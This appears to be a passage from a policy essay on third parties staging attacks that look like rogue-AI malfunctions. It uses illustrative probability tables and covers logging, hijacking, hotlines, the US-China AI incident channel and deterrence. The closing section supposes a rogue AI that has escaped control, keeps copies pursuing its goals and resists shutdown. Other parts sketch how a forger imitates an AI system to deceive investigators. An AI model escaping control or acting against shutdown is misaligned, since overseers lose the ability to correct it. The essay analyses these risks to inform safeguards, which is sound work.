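A fake malfunction is easier to believe if real ones happen often. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, predicts that they will, and calls them "normal AI accidents". He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is little slack, some accidents will happen whatever safety devices people add. Companies and governments are now putting AI agents, which act fast and unpredictably, into systems that were already like this. Jackson is mostly concerned with the economy, though, and his examples, which include deleted company code and leaked information,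 don't show how often a weapon will misfire.

The three-way calculation shows how more malfunctions would change the attacked state's judgement. As before, O stands for an ordered attack, R for a rogue AI and T for a staged attack, and the evidence is a matching fingerprint and no sign of mobilization. Only the starting chances change, and all of them are illustrative.

| Assumption | Starting chances of O, R and T | After both findings |
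|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 50%, 40%, 10% | 19%, 69%, 12% |
| Malfunctions more likely | 25%, 65%, 10% | 7%, 84%, 9% |
| Staging also twice as likely | 20%, 60%, 20% | 6%, 77%, 17% |

In the second row, the chance that someone staged the attack falls from 12 to 9 per cent, so the third party is slightly better hidden. In the third row, it rises from 12 to 17 per cent, so the third party is in more danger of discovery.

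The third party's cover depends on the ratio of stagings to malfunctions. The fingerprint match is two-thirds as likely if someone staged the attack as if the AI really malfunctioned, and the missing mobilization is equally likely either way. Together, the two findings reduce the odds of staging against malfunction to two-thirds of the starting odds, whatever they were. The third party therefore gains cover if malfunctions multiply faster than stagings, and loses some if stagings multiply faster.

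Nobody knows how often AI agents misbehave by themselves or how often someone stages an attack to look that way. Past cases are a poor guide to the odds of staging, because a successful staging would be recorded as a malfunction. The 2026 incidents were all cases of agents misbehaving by themselves, and no staged AI attack is publicly known, so a government that counted past cases would put the odds of staging close to zero. That estimate would help whoever first tried to stage one.

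Frequent malfunctions help a saboteur who wants to stay hidden more than one who wants to start a war, unless the attacked state no longer excuses its rival's accidents. The chance that the rival's leaders ordered the attack is only 7 per cent in the second row and 6 per cent in the third, so a government that retaliates only against ordered attacks would have even less reason to retaliate than in the earlier example. A government that punishes its rival for anything its AI does would add O and R, get 91 or 83 per cent, and still pass an 80 per cent threshold.

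A real malfunction may also be repeatable, so the accused state could test for one. If it had recorded its AI's inputs, its engineers could feed them to the same model and see whether it attacks. They would need many runs, because many models make partly random choices and might fire in one run but not the next. If the model never fired, they would have some reason to suspect an imitation, although a broken part or a garbled message could still have caused a real accident. If it fired every time, the inputs themselves might be false, and comparing them with other recordings of the same place and time could reveal that someone had tampered with the sensors.

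The attacked state could not check most of this. It would have to trust that its rival had used the right model and the right inputs. If the accused state had given a neutral party a cryptographic hash of the model in advance, an observer could confirm that the engineers were testing that same model. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The observer would still need proof that the registered model was the one in the weapon. Even without an observer, the accused state's own leaders could use the test to learn whether they can honestly deny responsibility.

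### Fewer witnesses and more records

When a crewed aircraft bombs the wrong country, the pilot and the officers who passed on his orders know what those orders were. If AI replaces most of those people, fewer can say that no order existed. A rival might not believe them anyway, since they work for the accused state. The greater loss may be that the rival's spies would have fewer worried conversations to overhear.

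A machine can, however, record everything it sensed, every message it received and every action it took. Such a log could be far more complete than a pilot's memory, but only if someone decided to keep it. The closest public evidence is discouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, KJZZ reports, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Four said their projects' requirements did not match those guidelines, which came in a nonbinding memo.

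Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and a military could keep logs without monitoring them. Still, an accused state would be unwise to assume that the record it needs will exist.

If the log does exist, the accused state holds it and could falsify it, so the attacked state has to decide whether to trust it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) takes the accused state's side of the problem and calls for a rule excluding accusations based on classified evidence that state cannot test. It suggests that governments could protect their sources by submitting evidence under seal, as international criminal courts allow. An attacked state could fairly ask for the same rule when the accused state offers a secret log as proof of innocence. A neutral body might examine the log for both states, but it could hardly do so in the first hour.

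### Reaching a force through its software

The more a force depends on software and data instead of human operators, the more of it a third party can tamper with remotely, and AI is making the necessary skills more common. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI available by April 2026 made offensive hacking far more accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges. But entering a military network and making a specific weapon act in a specific way is much harder than solving a hacking challenge.

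Malicious software may also become harder to trace. Just Security, an online national security journal, describes "agentic implants", small AI models that run on a victim's computer and make tactical decisions. Google's threat researchers have already seen early versions of AI-powered malware. An implant that needs less guidance can contact its controller less often. Such contacts helped investigators distinguish Turla from the Iranians whose tools it was using.

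The obvious defence is to authenticate commands, so that a weapon accepts only messages signed with the right key. Johnson recommends better authentication codes in his article for the Modern War Institute. These would stop many crude hijacking attempts, but they protect less as more decisions are delegated to the weapon, because it then receives fewer commands. A third party could falsify the weapon's sensor data instead of its orders.

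An accused state could publish a signed command and let outsiders verify the signature, but it cannot easily show that it never sent one, because it could be withholding the message. Even a genuine signature does not show who used the key. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings an investigator might make: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. The paper cites the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, which treats an operation's origin in government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" on its own against a state. A government that followed this advice would be harder to deceive with a hijacked system, but it would also find it harder to hold a guilty rival to account.

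### Faster decisions and faster analysis

Johnson fears that AI will make crises move too fast for investigators to keep up. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) describes an imagined collision between a Taiwanese patrol boat and a Chinese autonomous vessel in 2030. China's AI systems classify the collision as deliberate and recommend countermeasures. Taiwan's systems classify those countermeasures as aggression and automatically deploy missile batteries. The two sides' systems keep escalating in response to each other, human operators cannot keep up with the recommendations, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Nobody stages the collision in this scenario, but a third party could stage one in the hope of setting off the same chain of events.

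The scenario is fictional, and its speed depends on Johnson's assumption that diplomats get no chance to intervene. But real missiles also leave little time. AI Frontiers says that governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike, and that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could leave them fewer than ten. It also points out that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days and dropped them later, and they might have used one if they had had less time.

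A staged AI malfunction would often not create such a deadline. Once a rogue drone has exploded, the attacked government may have no missile to intercept and no reason to respond within ten minutes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Waiting becomes dangerous if leaders think the next attack could destroy their ability to respond, and it may become impossible if their defences respond automatically. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that autonomous cyber defences are often designed without a real-time override, because they must act quickly to be useful. Such a system might hit back at the wrong country before anyone had looked at the evidence.

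AI could also speed up the investigation, because it can search logs and compare code much faster than people can. The attacked state could do this analysis itself, on evidence from its own territory, so it would not need to trust its rival. It would still have to guard against relying too heavily on its software.

The United States did not seem well prepared for this in early 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization, warned in February that the government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack had used new AI capabilities. CNAS also expects most AI-enabled attacks to be harder to detect than the one Anthropic caught on its own platform. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists the end of confident attribution among the possible dangers of powerful AI, partly because AI-generated disinformation could hide who was responsible. The paper recommends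 that governments plan for this risk but does not estimate how likely it is.

Faster analysis also cannot supply evidence that investigators have not yet collected. Divers still have to find the wreckage, manufacturers have to look up serial numbers, and a rival has to agree to open its records. If those steps take three weeks, cutting the computer analysis from a day to a minute barely shortens the investigation.

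### Shared models and secret ones

Armed forces are already bringing civilian language models into their systems, according to AI Frontiers. If several militaries build on the same model, a third party can get hold of it more easily and use it to imitate a rival's system, but investigators should also find the imitation less convincing. Suppose that in the second row of the table a forger was as likely as the real system to produce a matching fingerprint, because both could use the same model. The match would then not help investigators distinguish a forgery from the real system. The final chance of a staged attack would be about 12 per cent instead of 9, and that of a malfunction about 81 per cent instead of 84, while that of an ordered attack would stay at about 7 per cent.

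This assumes that officials understand how little a shared model proves. In the interview about the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. He didn't blame Beijing for any particular attack, and anyone can download some of those models. But in a crisis, a description of the software like that could easily become an accusation against the country that made it.

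A shared model can help an innocent state because its rival can obtain a copy without asking permission and test whether the supposed malfunction is possible. If the same fault appears in other countries' systems, the case for a genuine accident is stronger. The test is less useful if the accused state has heavily modified the model for military use.

A secret military model is much harder to imitate, but the attacked state may never have seen it in action either. AI Frontiers predicts that states will hide what their military AI can do, so two such systems may first meet in a real crisis. A forger would then only need to match what the attacked state expects of its rival's AI, which may be based on rumours and old demonstrations. Secrecy protects the accused state best when the attacked state's spies know the model well and third parties do not.

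The accused state would immediately recognize a poor imitation of its model. But to explain the flaws to its rival, it would have to reveal how the real model behaves, and the rival would have to trust that description.

### The dispute over human control of nuclear weapons

Sceptics think leaders' refusal to give up control of nuclear weapons removes the worst danger. In a widely reported study from King's College London, language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. An essay in AI Frontiers calls this result nearly irrelevant, because no political leader would hand over the most important decision of his life. American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Under China's system, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order nuclear use,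 and a ruler who has gathered that much power is unlikely to give it to a machine. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for projects that would use AI in nuclear decisions.

The published requests are weaker evidence than the political argument, since a military would presumably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects secret. But the political argument is a good one, and it implies that a nuclear launch staged to look like the work of a rogue AI would be hard to believe. If neither side lets AI launch its missiles, an incoming missile will look like a human decision or a human mistake. A person must also decide whether to retaliate and can ask who was responsible, as Petrov in effect did.

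However, Johnson's argument doesn't depend on giving AI the launch codes. A catalytic attack works by deceiving people, and a leader with complete control of his weapons can still use them against the wrong country. Most of Johnson's case predates the essay, but it amounts to a reply. He says that AI shortens the time for a decision and that operators tend to trust a machine's judgement without understanding its limits (automation bias). An officer who has relied on a warning system for years may approve its conclusion almost automatically, so that a human is in the loop but contributes little to the decision.

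Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, also worries that states use some of the same warning and command networks for conventional and nuclear forces. If a third party attacked such a network under a false flag, the victim might conclude that its rival was preparing a nuclear first strike. A staged malfunction could have the same effect. For example, an autonomous drone might appear to go astray and destroy a radar that watches for both aircraft and nuclear missiles. The attacked state would fear for its deterrent even though the drone has no nuclear role.

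The two sides agree more than they seem to. AI Frontiers also argues that AI is making nuclear war more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and faster weapons, and its title attributes the danger to humans. The two sides disagree about how reliable a human decision is as a safeguard. Johnson draws on general psychology, past false alarms and invented scenarios, none of which involves a leader facing a faked AI attack. The sceptics can point to two cases in which somebody had time to doubt, that of Petrov and that of Pakistan's air force, which went on alert after the hoax call in 2008 but did not attack.

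### Where AI helps the deceiver

Deception probably becomes easier with small autonomous drones that run on a widely available model, malfunction often and keep poor logs. A third party could copy them cheaply, and the accused state would struggle to show that it had not launched its own. Deception becomes harder with a distinctive system that several countries can track and whose owner keeps careful records, if the owner will let others inspect them. Hijacking is the exception, because tracking would confirm that the owner's real weapon fired. Giving the AI more control helps a hijacker whenever false data can make the weapon attack without a human order.

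The time available to investigate an attack matters at least as much as the technology. Two distant powers whose forces could survive a first strike can wait to examine the wreckage and the logs. Neighbours with automated defences, mixed command networks and a few minutes' warning may have to act on a technical signature that seems to identify the attacker, before better evidence is available.

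## Delay, hotlines and joint investigation as safeguards

Schelling recommended that governments have forces that could survive a first strike. A government with such forces can retaliate as effectively next week as today, so it loses little by finding out who attacked it before it responds.

### What waiting is worth

The formula for deciding when to retaliate also gives the value of waiting. B is again the gain from punishing a guilty state, C is the loss from punishing an innocent one, and p is the probability of guilt. Suppose C is four times B and the government is 85 per cent sure, which is above the 80 per cent threshold for retaliating. If it retaliates now, its expected gain is 0.85B − 0.15 × 4B, or 0.25B. If it waits for evidence that settles the question, it retaliates only against a guilty rival, and its expected gain is 0.85B. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6B, which equals (1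 − p)C, the expected loss from punishing an innocent state. If the evidence has only an even chance of settling the question, waiting is worth half as much.

The government should wait if the expected loss from delay is less than 0.6B, the value of waiting. Suppose it fears a 5 per cent chance that a second attack will cripple its forces, that it would lose 20B if this happened, and that only an immediate strike can prevent it. The expected loss from waiting is then B, so the government should strike at 85 per cent confidence. If tougher forces cut the chance of a crippling attack to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.2B and the government should wait, even though the evidence against the rival is the same.

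Waiting can also spoil some of the evidence. An innocent accused state that expects retaliation will probably put its forces on alert. The attacked state may mistake this mobilization for a sign of guilt, even though it began after the attack and only earlier preparations should count. Meanwhile, a third party can attack again or plant more clues.

### Measures that make sense whoever did it

A government under pressure to act has options besides retaliation. The players in RAND's exercise looked for "no-regret" responses that would be worth taking whoever was responsible. According to Smith and colleagues, the players suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps make a second attack less harmful, and so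 reduce the fear that pushed the players towards harsher action.

In every run, the players questioned whether the United States government could shut down so many machines at once. It would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate them, including foreign companies. The players also did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how much harm their emergency measures would do. Some wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because an attacker might already control the software.

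The term "no-regret" is also a little too generous. A rival may see a sudden effort to protect military command systems as preparation for war. In 2012, Turla planted evidence on a computer it had broken into. Isolating a computer prevents this, but the Solar Sunrise investigators learned more by leaving the intruders connected.

### The 1971 agreement and the lines to Moscow

A government that has time can ask its rival what happened, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1971 to help each other do this. Article 2 of their *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, requires each side to immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must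 try to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires a similar warning if either side detects unidentified objects or signs of interference with its missile-warning systems. Article 5 lets either side request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents. For urgent messages, they agreed to use mainly the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The word "unexplained" matters in a staged attack because neither government has to know who was responsible before it calls. Article 3 would also cover the false alerts that worry Johnson. In a double-sided attack, two calls reporting interference on the same night would strongly suggest that a third party was behind it. But a government may be reluctant to admit to a feared rival that its warning system is unreliable. The agreement also covers only nuclear dangers, so it probably would not apply to a drone that seemed to go astray and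 killed people in a city.

In 1985 the two governments signed a "common understanding" about their 1971 agreement, and some accounts say it extended the agreement to nuclear terrorism. The Los Angeles Times' short report on the signing, *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, does not mention terrorists, and it quotes an American official as saying that the understandings reached that spring "break no new ground". The 1971 wording does not depend on who set off the weapon, so it should already have covered a terrorist's bomb of unknown origin.

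A US Senate working group led by Sam Nunn and John Warner had third parties in mind in 1983 when it proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union set up centres to watch for possible nuclear incidents and stay in contact during acts of nuclear terrorism. The centres that the two governments agreed to in 1987 had a narrower job (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). They mostly exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require, and they were better suited to preventing crises than to managing them.

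Even so, the routine is useful. Staff at the American centre are on duty around the clock, and people on the two sides test the line by contacting each other every two hours. When the United States raised its military alert on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". A falsely accused state could use the same kind of line to explain why its forces were moving.

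Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's warning system detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centre would have delivered the notice to the right people, but they admit that there is little public evidence of how much the centres have reduced the risk of war.

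### What a denial is worth

Authenticating a message is much easier than judging whether it is true. The Mumbai hoaxer reached Pakistan's president by telephone, but to use a dedicated government line he would have had to take over the equipment or recruit an insider. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that the centres' channel gives both sides confidence that messages are authentic. A government that is still unsure can call back on a second line and ask an official it knows to confirm the message. An AI that had spread widely through communications networks would make this harder, so players in one of the RAND runs wanted a trusted system separate from the ordinary ones.

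An authenticated message denying that a government ordered the attack proves only who sent it. A guilty government would probably send the same denial. The earlier calculation with O (ordered), R (rogue) and T (staged) can show how weak this evidence is if we start from the matching fingerprint alone and then add the denial. The new figures are also illustrative.

| Message from the accused state | Likelihood under O, R and T | O | R | T |
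|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| A bare denial | 0.9, 1, 1 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| An offer to let outsiders inspect its records within a day | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | 15% | 73% | 12% |

The denial barely changes the odds of guilt because guilty and innocent states are almost equally likely to make it. If a state makes the offer instead, the odds change a great deal because the offer would be dangerous for a guilty state. But neither message helps distinguish a rogue AI from a staged attack, since leaders who gave no order could honestly send either message in both cases.

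A state's report that it has lost control of a system is more useful if it comes before any accusation, because it is then unlikely to be an excuse invented in response. A state that has already reported a stolen model or a lost drone is also harder to frame with it. Regular reports of small accidents would help both sides estimate how often real malfunctions happen, which they now have to guess. A state planning a deliberate attack could file a false report first, but that would warn its target.

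### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun to build something similar for AI, after a first attempt that went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi Jinping seemed to favour an emergency line during AI talks in California in 2023. But at follow-up talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

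After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" instead. Both governments also announced a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November according to Washington and in November according to Beijing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

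Yang, citing several accounts, describes the early channel as an open line between Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff. The two men also handle trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs might disrupt the line. Neither has an obvious reason to know operational details, such as whether a particular drone was switched off the night before.

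On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He described a direct channel through which each country would alert the other to serious incidents. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle the alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he did not say whether the channel was already working.

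After the hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which also produced the understanding on military AI, Trump announced that the two countries would develop "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them, and does not mention the incident channel. As of 21 November, the meeting had produced no published procedure for using the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

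The missing details would matter a lot after a staged attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

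Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff. The OpenAI warning that sat in an Australian government inbox until the next afternoon supports that view.

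Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. These categories suit incidents that officials already understand, but after a staged attack they would not know which applied. The channel would work better if, like the 1971 agreement, it covered unexplained incidents. It should also let the attacked state ask questions. If someone has imitated a Chinese model, Beijing may have no incident to report, because nothing has happened to its own systems.

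### Opening the records

An offer to open records is worth much more if somebody accepts it. Suppose inspectors accept the offer in the table and find that the suspect system was switched off during the attack. Assume that this finding has a 90 per cent chance if a third party staged the attack, and only a 5 per cent chance otherwise, because the accused state would have had to falsify its records convincingly. The chance that a third party staged the attack then rises from 12 to 71 per cent, while the chance of an ordered attack falls to 5 per cent and that of a rogue AI to 24 per cent. This reasoning fails if the real system was hijacked, because it would then have been switched on, and the inspectors would have to look for an intruder.

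A joint investigation might require the accused state to reveal where its systems were, what they had sensed, which commands they had received and how its model behaves. An enemy could use this information to attack the systems or imitate them. The investigation might also expose a separate failure, such as a stolen model that nobody had reported. An innocent state therefore has good reasons to refuse, so refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

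A neutral team could reduce the damage by working inside the accused state and reporting only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether any copy of the model had been running at the time. The attacked state would also have to show the team the wreckage or the affected computers, and it might object that this would reveal the weakness the attackers had used. Even a good inspection system could tempt a government to stage an attack on itself to get inspectors into its rival's most secret programme.

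The two states should settle the rules before a crisis, when neither knows which of them will one day be accused. Refusing to follow them would then look more suspicious, because the state would be breaking its own promise. But such arrangements may not survive the hostility that makes them necessary. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to share technical signs of cyber threats to keep a misunderstood incident from causing a crisis. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* reports that they suspended the related working group after the Ukraine crisis. The risk reduction centres, however, stayed in contact even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A technical office with a routine job may be easier to keep open than a diplomatic working group.

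### An international body to assign blame

Governments could go further and create a permanent international body to investigate such attacks. It could hire specialists in advance, agree on standards of evidence and keep confidential samples of military AI models. An accused state might trust investigators from several countries more than the government threatening to attack it. Other states would find it easier to stay out of a war if the investigators had cast doubt on the accusation.

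Governments already have some means of sharing such findings. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre shares data on who carried out cyberattacks with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and first used this system to report on the SolarWinds attack in 2020. But one government circulating its own evidence is very different from a neutral body reaching a verdict.

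The strongest objection is that the body would depend on the states involved for much of its evidence. It could not force a great power to open a military network, and intelligence agencies would probably withhold their best sources. If the body needed every member's consent to act, the guilty state could block it, and the third party might be a member too. If it decided by majority, the losing side could call the verdict political. It would also have to publish enough of its method to be believed, which would help forgers learn what to imitate.

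A joint investigation body might work better if it reported only which explanations the evidence had ruled out, rather than naming a culprit. It could report, for example, that the weapon could not have come from the accused state's territory. Such a finding would often be enough to stop a retaliation. Reaching it would still take time, so the body would help only governments that could wait.

### Punishing whoever staged the attack

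The two states could also try to deter the scheme by threatening to punish whoever carries it out. Let s be the third party's chance of getting its war, G the war's value to it, e the chance of exposure and P the harm it would suffer from the punishment. If it cares about nothing else, the scheme is worthwhile only if sG is greater than eP. With an 80 per cent chance at each of the five steps to war, s is about one in three. If the chance of exposure is one in two, P has to be about two-thirds of G to deter the third party. If the chance at each step is 50 per cent instead, one-sixteenth of G is enough. Deterring a third party that overestimates its ability to deceive will take a stronger threat.

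This works best against a state with territory, trade and a government that wants to survive. The attacked and accused states would both have a grievance against it, so they could promise in advance to punish it together. They would need to be as careful about this accusation as about the first one, because a government that had ordered the attack itself could plant evidence of a third party to escape blame. But the threat adds very little deterrence against Kahn's desperate nation.

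An armed group may be hard to find and may already face arrest or death, so the threat of more punishment is less likely to deter it. Governments can threaten the states that shelter the group, if those states can control it, but they can do more by reducing its chance of success. A government could announce that it will respond to every serious attack, but only after investigating. This would make it harder for a group to provoke a quick war, while an ordinary aggressor would still have to expect a response. However, an aggressor seizing territory could use the delay to fortify its position.

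It is unclear what would count as punishing an AI that acts alone. Deleting one copy may not matter to it if other copies can pursue the same goals. If it expects people to shut it down once they discover it, whether or not it has staged an attack, the threat of shutdown gives it no reason to hold back. To deter it, governments would have to offer it better treatment in return for restraint, but they might refuse, and the AI might not believe the offer. The RAND players said they would need to understand a rogue AI's motives before they could communicate with it. Governments can punish people who build or run AI systems carelessly, which gives those people a reason to prevent an escape but would not deter a system that had already escaped.
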